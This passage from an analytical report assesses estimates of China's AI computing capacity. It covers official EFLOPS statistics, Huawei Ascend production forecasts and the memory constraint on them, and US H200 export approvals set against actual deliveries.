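2. Inference chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, so companies need 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so companies need another 128,000.
4. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

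The last step divides by 20 per cent, which multiplies the answer by five. Corvino says the 20 per cent comes from conversations and from the range that others commonly propose, and gives 10 to 30 per cent as a plausible range. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 per cent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips that sit unused for eight months of the year. The number actually working at an average moment is much lower. Spread over a full year, 298 million hours of training comes to about 34,000 H100e:

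237,000 + 34,000 = 271,000

271,000 ÷ 0.20 = 1.36 million

Under Corvino's own definition, the central estimate should be about half the published one. The published total would hold if the 20 per cent meant the share of chips that have entered regular service, but then four fifths of China's computing power would be in transit, in reserve or not yet set up. That is hard to believe while Chinese companies are paying to smuggle chips and to rent others abroad.

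The two totals also differ in scope. Corvino describes the result as a stock of chips that China has purchased, whereas the supply-side total includes more than a million H100e of rented computing. The published demand estimate is 1.5 times the 1.8 million H100e inside China, and the recalculated one is 0.75 times that figure. Both comparisons are inexact because some of the workloads must run on rented chips.

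The two authors worked separately and their methods share few inputs, so the estimates seem to be independent. But the near-perfect match between them was luck and is weak evidence, because a utilisation rate of 15 or 25 per cent would have been as defensible as 20 and would have given 3.7 or 2.2 million.

### China's official statistics

China's industry ministry reports the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, its term for computing suited to AI, in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. An H100 can do about 0.99 petaflops, or 0.00099 EFLOPS, of dense 16-bit arithmetic, which allows a simple conversion:

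1,590 EFLOPS ÷ 0.00099 = about 1.6 million H100e

The H100e is defined by 8-bit speed, but using 16-bit speed instead would make little difference, because most of the chips involved are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

| Date | Official capacity, EFLOPS | Equivalent in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | 0.76 million |
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
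| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

The first figure comes from the Digital China Summit (2025). The second comes from a ministry speech covered by the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). Vice-minister Zhang Yunming gave the third and fourth, as China Daily (2026) and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported. The fifth comes from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

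ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.82 million H100e for chips inside China is 1.13 times the official figure for the end of 2025 and 0.96 times the official figure for March 2026. The March figure is probably the better check. Most of the chips ChinaTalk counted were sold by the end of 2025, and if chips take four months to deploy after sale, as Cottier and Bye assume, the last of these would be running by about April. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's would raise the total to 2.02 million H100e, or 1.06 times the March figure.

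This is the best support for any of the national totals. ChinaTalk's sum doesn't use the official statistics, and a reader pointed them out in the comments. However, they don't confirm the 2.8 million total, because they cover only capacity in China and not computing rented abroad.

#### What could break the comparison

Numerical precision matters most when comparing these totals. The National Data Administration, a separate government agency, also put capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 EFLOPS), and Huanqiu (2026) reports that it labelled the figure as 16-bit. But it is unclear how data centres calculate the numbers they report. If they used 8-bit speeds, or advertised speeds that are doubled by assuming the chip skips zeros, the official total would equal only 0.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's sum would be more than twice as high.

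The official total may include older and weaker data-centre cards that ChinaTalk doesn't count, which would raise it relative to ChinaTalk's. IDC's 2025 figures include about 1.67 million more Nvidia cards than Epoch AI's H20 count can account for. If those were weaker cards worth 0.1 to 0.2 H100e each, they would add between 170,000 and 330,000 H100e. However, data centres may leave smuggled chips out of their returns, which would make the official total too low.

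Some of the capacity may not exist, or may be installed but rarely used. Local governments have had reason to exaggerate, because Beijing encouraged them to build AI data centres ahead of demand. In the August 2025 speech that gave the June figures, vice-minister Xiong Jijun described data-centre racks as "in use" but didn't describe the 788 EFLOPS that way, according to Huanqiu (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in a November 2025 report that use of AI data centres varied widely, and that those led by local governments or state investors in particular needed to deliver more value.

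Corvino's 20 per cent is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement, carried by Xinhua, that computing facilities nationwide had a utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent in mid-2026. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. The ministry's rate covers all computing facilities, including ordinary servers, and might count a rack as used once it has equipment in it.

Official bodies also give different totals. According to the Internet Info Agency (2026), the head of the National Institute of Data Development put capacity at 2.4 million petaflops (2,400 EFLOPS) at the end of June 2026. That is 10 per cent above the ministry's figure for the same date. The government also doesn't directly control most of this computing. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) says that a national trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule work on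 110,000 petaflops, which is 7 per cent of the total at the end of 2025.

#### IDC's forecast and the jump in late 2025

In February 2025 IDC (2025), working with the Chinese server maker Inspur, forecast that China's intelligent computing capacity would reach 1,037 EFLOPS that year. The official figure for the end of the year was 1,590 EFLOPS, so the forecast scores 0.65. Gu reported that IDC had started from 725 EFLOPS in 2024 and expected growth of 43 per cent. If that starting point was right, the official figure implies growth of 119 per cent.

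Capacity in the official series rose by only 40 EFLOPS between the first quarter of 2025 and the end of June, then by 802 EFLOPS in the second half of the year. The jump is suspiciously large and may reflect a change of definition, which could make a good forecast look inaccurate.

The ministry had almost certainly changed its unit at some earlier point. An older government plan, translated by CSET, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS for all types of computing by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35 per cent, or about 105 EFLOPS. By the first quarter of 2025, intelligent computing still made up 35 per cent of the total but had reached 748 EFLOPS, seven times the target. A switch to a lower precision, at which the same chips score much higher, explains this better than a sevenfold overshoot with an unchanged share. It also undermines the comparison in Harithas's *Securing the AGI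 Laurel* between the 300 EFLOPS target and American H100s rated at 4 petaflops each. That rating is the advertised 8-bit speed with zeros skipped, which is four times the dense 16-bit speed.

There is less reason to think the unit changed again in 2025. IDC's starting point of 725 is close to the ministry's 748 for early 2025, so both probably used the same unit. Tao labels the 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 as 16-bit, and the National Data Administration gave its December figure the same label. The government also treats the figures as one series. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives growth of 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, which is the increase from 788 to 2,185.

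A change in coverage is more plausible. The increase of only 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025 is the odd figure. It equals about 40,000 H100e, when Huawei alone was probably shipping around 100,000 a quarter. The average increase of 400 EFLOPS a quarter in late 2025 is less unusual, since capacity grew by about 300 EFLOPS in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Officials may have been slow to record new clusters in early 2025 and caught up later, perhaps as monitoring improved.

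Even so, IDC's forecast of a 312 EFLOPS increase over the year, or about 315,000 H100e, was much too low. Huawei alone shipped between 372,000 and 559,000 H100e in 2025. Including chips from other Chinese designers, H20s sold before the cut-off and median estimates for smuggling, the year's supply was roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e. Some of those chips would not have been running by December, but the official increase of about 850,000 H100e from the first quarter onwards is much closer to that supply than IDC's forecast.

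IDC has since raised its estimate for 2025. In September 2026 it forecast 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9 per cent from 2025, according to TMTPost's *IDC：智能体重塑算力基础设施*. That implies a revised figure of about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025. The original forecast scores 0.76 against that figure.

### The claim of a 6,000-fold underestimate

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported the new official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS in a story that Malaysia's The Star carried under the headline *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The "current estimates" were the Chinese entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, so the comparison doesn't show that analysts had missed almost all of China's computing power. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives a baseline of about 0.31 EFLOPS. About 320 H100s could supply that much at 16-bit speeds, and nobody studying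 the subject thought China had so little computing power.

The Top500 lists only machines whose owners choose to enter them. Chinese institutions had largely stopped doing so, as the story explains, and companies everywhere leave out many of their AI clusters. The list also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI doesn't. Converting the official figure to that standard would reduce it to 120 to 230 EFLOPS, according to the story. That would leave a gap of about 400 to 700 times, most of it due to machines that were never entered.

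In June 2026 a Chinese system called LineShine took first place in the TOP500 at 2.2 EFLOPS (TOP500, 2026). Adding it to the earlier baseline would cut the 6,000-fold gap to about 750-fold, even though China's AI computing power had not changed. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, published the same month as the headline, is about 1,800 EFLOPS, and the official figure was 5 per cent higher.

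### China's share of the world's compute

ChinaTalk compares its total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e for the world and concludes that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's compute. Other shares can be calculated from the same numbers, depending on which chips are included.

| Chips included | Running total, H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
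| Plus other Chinese designers | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Plus computing rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

These account for most of the disagreement between published shares. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, but that figure covered only the chips in the first row. Later that month it added smuggled chips to its data. Its higher median estimate for smuggling raises the last two rows to 10 and 15 per cent. Epoch AI also wrote that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e, in line with the 10 per cent.

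Uncertainty about the world total has less effect. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the total in its ownership data by about 1 million H100e. If ChinaTalk used the uncorrected total, the correction would raise its estimates of China's share to 9.6 and 15 per cent.

A second method gives a similar estimate for chips inside China. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. It put 72 per cent of the computing power in the US and about 10 per cent in China. Smugglers' false paperwork could make the estimate for China too low, but the method doesn't involve guessing a detection rate.

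The 15 per cent from Epoch AI's cluster study and ChinaTalk's 14 per cent measure different things. The first is the share of known clusters that were in China in early 2025, while the second includes more than a million H100e in other countries. China's share has also been falling, according to Epoch AI, and the official statistics are consistent with this. Official capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, while the world's has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The Chinese and world totals being compared therefore need to be from the same date. China's official capacity in March 2026 was 9.5 per cent of the world total for December 2025, but about 7 per cent of what the world would have had by March if it grew 3.3-fold a year.

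Rented computing creates a different problem, because the same chip can be counted under several countries. If Oracle owns the chips that ByteDance uses in Johor, they count as American in ownership data, Malaysian in customs data and Chinese in ChinaTalk's total. Adding China's 14 per cent to the 71 per cent owned by the American cloud companies would count some chips twice.

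## Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts of how many AI chips Huawei would make in 2026 ranged from 250,000 to "a few million". SemiAnalysis gave the low figure because it thought Huawei would run short of memory. The high one came from US officials deciding whether Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. There is no full-year count yet, but IDC's figures for January to June suggest Huawei will ship a little over a million. Forecasts of legal imports were further off. Researchers wrote about hundreds of thousands or even millions of H200s, but Nvidia had probably delivered fewer than 100,000 by November, when it said it had stopped deliveries.

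### What forecasters expected of Huawei

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would complete 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, less than half its estimate for 2025. The same article made a looser claim, that Huawei would not make "even 1 million" Ascends without more foreign memory. An output of 700,000 would be consistent with that claim but not with the first forecast.

Bloomberg's sources described Huawei's plans. They said it intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. The two numbers fit together exactly if a quarter of 910Cs fail in packaging, as CSIS's industry sources said:

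(1,600,000 ÷ 2) × 0.75 = 600,000

This may be a coincidence, because Huawei also makes Ascends other than the 910C.

In December 2025 McGuire took 1 million Huawei chips as the median case for 2026 and 2 million as the aggressive case. In both cases, half were 910Cs and half were the new, weaker Ascend 950s. McGuire assumed the growth rates and did not model factories or memory. The median case multiplied a 2025 figure of 400,000 chips by 2.5. If the 2025 figure were IDC's count of 812,000, Huawei would need to grow by only 23 per cent to reach 1 million.

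DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), published in April, forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators that year, up 136 per cent from 2025, and that Huawei would account for more than half, or at least 1.06 million. That growth rate implies that Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 in 2025, whereas IDC counted 1.65 million. DIGITIMES must therefore be counting a narrower category than IDC or estimating far fewer shipments in the same one.

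### The memory argument

SemiAnalysis's forecast comes from a short division. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000

The top of the range, 300,000 chips, would take 2.4 million stacks. Neither number accounts for packages that fail. If a quarter fail, 2 million stacks would yield only about 190,000 working chips.

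On this account, Huawei had plenty of processor dies. SemiAnalysis calculated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. It argued that Beijing also saw memory as the bottleneck, because Chinese trade negotiators had asked the US to relax its controls on memory but not those on chip-making lithography or access to TSMC. This is reasonable evidence, although the negotiators may have asked for memory because they thought the US was more likely to agree to it.

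The estimate of 2 million high-bandwidth memory stacks is the forecast's weak point, because CXMT had shipped very little of this memory and so had no record to extrapolate from. SemiAnalysis also wrote that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity, which implies that 2 million would take less than 5 per cent of that capacity. CXMT was short of the equipment to convert ordinary memory lines, and its yields were still low. If it solved those problems a few months early, it could make more than twice as many stacks as forecast by moving another 5 per cent of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory.

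Erich Grunewald agreed that memory would limit Huawei's output but estimated the supply at about 7 million stacks, enough for 875,000 packages. He expected about 590,000 of those to work, which implies that about a third would fail. At the same failure rate, SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks would yield about 170,000 working chips. The two published estimates of finished chips differ by a factor of about two, while the estimates of memory supply behind them differ by a factor of 3.5.

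#### What could break it

Huawei could make more chips from the same memory by making 910Bs instead of 910Cs. A 910B uses four stacks, so 2 million stacks would be enough for 500,000 of them before losses. If Huawei can switch between the two, a forecast for 910Cs is a poor guide to total units.

Huawei could also use its own memory. On 18 September 2025, ten days after SemiAnalysis published its forecast, Huawei's Eric Xu announced that the Ascend 950PR would use a low-cost high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had designed. If CXMT supplies the silicon, Huawei's memory would compete with CXMT's own high-bandwidth memory for wafers and equipment. It would increase the total supply only if another factory made it or if it were easier to produce.

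Slower memory, such as that used in graphics cards and phones, is easier to get. SemiAnalysis considers it unsuitable for leading language models, both for modern training methods and for serving many users. That may well be right, but a count of accelerator cards would still include those with slow memory. The forecast could therefore be wrong about the number of chips even if its argument about computing power is correct.

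SemiAnalysis's forecast assumed no smuggling, though the firm acknowledged that routes might exist besides the one it had exposed. Each additional million smuggled memory stacks would supply 125,000 910Cs before losses. Foreign memory left over from 2025 would also allow more chips to be made, and Epoch AI thought there was enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

### The count for the first half of 2026

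Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to the IDC report summarised in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That is nearly twice SemiAnalysis's upper forecast for the whole year, although IDC's count is not limited to 910Cs.

IDC put Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2025 at more than 300,000, so the 572,000 for the first half of 2026 is nearly double the number a year earlier. Most of that growth had happened by the end of 2025. IDC counted 812,000 for the full year, which leaves at most 512,000 for the second half, and 572,000 is only about 12 per cent more than that. A shortage of some part would be expected to slow growth in this way.

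The count doesn't show that SemiAnalysis was wrong about CXMT. Suppose that Huawei had Epoch AI's leftover memory, enough for 280,000 910Cs, and that CXMT delivered half of SemiAnalysis's upper figure by June, enough for another 150,000. That makes 430,000. If the 572,000 chips were split evenly between 910Bs and 910Cs, they would have needed the memory of 429,000 910Cs:

286,000 + (286,000 ÷ 2) = 429,000

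SemiAnalysis's estimate of Chinese memory could therefore be barely consistent with first-half shipments. On these assumptions, though, the foreign memory would now be used up, and Huawei could make only 150,000 910Cs or 300,000 910Bs in the second half. If it ships another 572,000 chips with the same mix, it must have found over 2 million more stacks or used some other memory. Some of the chips shipped in early 2026 may have been finished in 2025, which would slightly ease the shortage.

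#### Provisional scores

If shipments in the second half match the first, the year's total will be 1.144 million. Huawei's revenue forecast gives some support for a total of this size. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Huawei expected AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60 per cent in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion or more. At $9,200 a chip, the 2025 average implied by IDC's count, Huawei would need to sell 1.3 million chips to earn $12 billion. If it sold only 300,000, it would have to charge $40,000 each to earn that much, and if it sold 3 million, it would have to charge $4,000.

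| Forecaster | Figure for 2026 | What it covers | Divided by 1.144 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs | 0.22–0.26 |
| Grunewald | 590,000 | 910Cs | 0.52 |
| Bloomberg's sources | 600,000 | 910Cs planned | 0.52 |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 910Cs and 950s | 0.87 |
| DIGITIMES | Over 1.06 million | Huawei's high-end accelerators | Over 0.93 |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million | 910Cs and 950s | 1.75 |
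| US officials | "A few million" | 910Cs Huawei could make | 1.75 or more |

The ratios overstate how far the low forecasts for the 910C fall short, because the 1.144 million chips include every Huawei model. No public count separates the models, but if half of the year's chips are 910Cs, the forecasts from Grunewald and Bloomberg's sources will be within 5 per cent of the 910C total, and SemiAnalysis's will be too low by a factor of about two.

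SemiAnalysis also predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. For Huawei's 2026 shipments to fall below SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure of 805,000, it would have to ship fewer than 233,000 in the second half, almost 60 per cent fewer than in the first. The looser claim that Huawei couldn't reach a million is more likely to hold, since it would only require second-half shipments to fall by a quarter, to below 428,000.

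The ranking would change, as it would for 2025, if IDC's definition is broad enough to include cards weaker than a 910B. If a fifth of the cards it counted were weaker, the comparable total would be about 915,000. McGuire's median would then be 9 per cent too high, and DIGITIMES's figure at least 16 per cent too high.

Huawei has given no total of its own. At its annual conference in September, it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). A shortage of memory, dies or packaging would explain this equally well, and a company can be short of supply at any level of output.

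ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Xu also said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. It adds that Huawei conceded in its press release that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. IDC has Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, by 678,000 cards to 572,000. Xu may have meant revenue or a later period, or may have left out smuggled chips and cheaper cards.

### How 200,000 became "a few million"

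In June 2025 the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Six months later, officials concluded that Huawei would be capable of producing "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. For both estimates to be right, Huawei's capacity would have to rise at least tenfold in a year, even if "a few million" meant only two million.

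The officials have not published the evidence for either number. The numbers may have come from different people, since Kessler works at the Commerce Department and Bloomberg attributed the later assessment of Huawei's systems to the White House. They may also measure different things. The June figure was too low, perhaps because it left out chips with TSMC dies. The December figure looks like an estimate of what Huawei could make if it had enough memory, which SemiAnalysis had put at over 5 million.

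The second number helped justify a change of policy. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Tom's Hardware reports that officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI accelerators to flooding the Chinese market in order to "overwhelm" Huawei, and chose something in between. They had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72.

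Four days after the announcement, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to question this reasoning. He pointed out that the CloudMatrix matches the NVL72 only by using more than five times as many chips (384 against 72), so the important figure is the total computing power Huawei can make. He also doubted that China could produce the 910C at scale "or even at all", because the 910Cs that had been dismantled contained Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory. Moolenaar asked Lutnick to provide, by 15 January, the analysis behind the decision.

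How much difference the H200 would make depends on Huawei's output. If Huawei made 3 million 910Cs, they would equal about 2.3 million H100e, and a million H200s, at one H100e each, would add 43 per cent. If Huawei instead ships 1.144 million chips, split evenly between 910Bs and 910Cs, they will equal about 635,000 H100e, and a million H200s would add nearly 160 per cent. The argument that China would soon have plenty of its own chips depended on the inflated figure of 3 million, though officials could have had other reasons to approve the sales, such as keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

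Moolenaar's doubts were also too strong, at least about quantity, since Huawei kept shipping chips at scale in 2026. But IDC's count can't show how many of those chips had dies made in China, because Huawei may still have been using up the last of its TSMC stock.

### H200s permitted, ordered and delivered

Figures for H200 exports to China varied widely, and only some were forecasts. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 3 million would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. McGuire used the scenario to show what was at stake and did not say that sales of this size were likely.

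A rule the Commerce Department published in January limited China to half as many chips as American customers bought and required an outside laboratory to test the chips first, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips, which has held up as an upper limit. The department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee disclosure reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), although that total includes AMD's MI325X as well as the H200.

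Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal purchases, mainly of H200s, to supply about 60 per cent of the total. That share is equivalent to about 480,000 H200s if the chips are compared by 8-bit speed, and to more if the comparison counts the B300's faster 4-bit mode.

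Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips by the end of 2025, far more than Nvidia had in stock, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. Nvidia told customers it would ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, as reported in LexisNexis' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*.

But in January Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing approved the import of several hundred thousand, mostly for three large internet companies (Business Recorder, 2026). Officials were still working out the conditions of the approvals, and buyers did not turn the approvals into orders, according to a source in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips to H200s.

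Nvidia had sold no H200s to China as of 24 February, according to the top US export enforcer, cited in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. None had shipped, and Lutnick said Beijing was blocking the purchases, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

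Deliveries picked up slightly over the summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, of up to 100,000 that the US had cleared them to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland, though they could use them in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would ship no more licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its revenue guidance, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

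| Number of chips | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario for 2026 |
| Over 2 million | Chinese companies' orders by the end of 2025 |
| Up to 1 million | The Institute for Progress's estimate of what the US rule could permit |
| About 480,000 | Grunewald's forecast, converted by 8-bit speed |
| Several hundred thousand | Beijing's first conditional approvals |
| Over 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips in US licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 |
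| 879,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips the US approved in the same months |
| 20,000 to 100,000 | Likely deliveries by November 2026 |

The last row is a rough estimate. The low end counts only ByteDance and Tencent, and the high end assumes all of the roughly ten cleared companies got 10,000 each. Grunewald's forecast for H200s was therefore too high by a factor of about 5 to 24. The other 40 per cent of his forecast comes to 128,000 B300 equivalents, which is below his interval. His total can still be right if Huawei's output and smuggling exceed what he expected, and IDC's count suggests Huawei's output might.

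McGuire appears to have treated approvals as deliveries when the House committee released its data. He told Reuters that over 30 per cent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The four listed companies the committee named had approval to buy 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the 879,000, but AsiaOne notes that it was not clear how many had shipped.

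IDC's figure for Nvidia could also be mistaken for support for the import forecasts. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, but almost none of these can have been legal sales of the H200, because Nvidia had delivered almost no H200s there. Nvidia's large-scale H20 sales had ended in April 2025, and at the pace of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, smugglers would have brought in about 140,000 accelerators. It is unclear what the rest were. According to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not specify which products it had counted or whether they included Nvidia's restricted B200 and B300.

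### Why forecasters missed Beijing's refusal

The US published its export rule, so forecasters could work out the cap and estimate how many chips Nvidia could spare. Beijing conveyed its policy to companies through customs agents and private meetings, and changed it from month to month. This gave forecasters much less to model, which made it tempting to treat US permission as the main constraint.

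However, China had already refused to let in the H20 after the US approved its sale in August 2025. McGuire called this refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" meant to get the US to approve better chips. McGuire's only alternative explanation was that Beijing didn't understand how short of chips it was. Under either explanation, China would probably have accepted the H200 in large numbers.

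Beijing's behaviour since then suggests that it may instead have understood the shortage and accepted it to guarantee customers for Huawei and the other domestic chipmakers. That would explain why it discussed tying H200 purchases to domestic chips and preferred companies to install their H200s outside the mainland. Chinese internet companies had no such reason to wait. Their orders showed how many chips they wanted to buy, but not how many the government would let them import.

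McGuire's reading was defensible in December 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said then that he was unsure whether Chinese companies would buy the H200, and Beijing's conditional approvals in January suggest that it had not yet decided. But a forecast made under that much uncertainty should have included a substantial chance of almost no sales. If Grunewald had expected 480,000 H200s with Beijing's consent and given even odds that it would refuse, his average would have been 240,000 and his range would have started close to zero.
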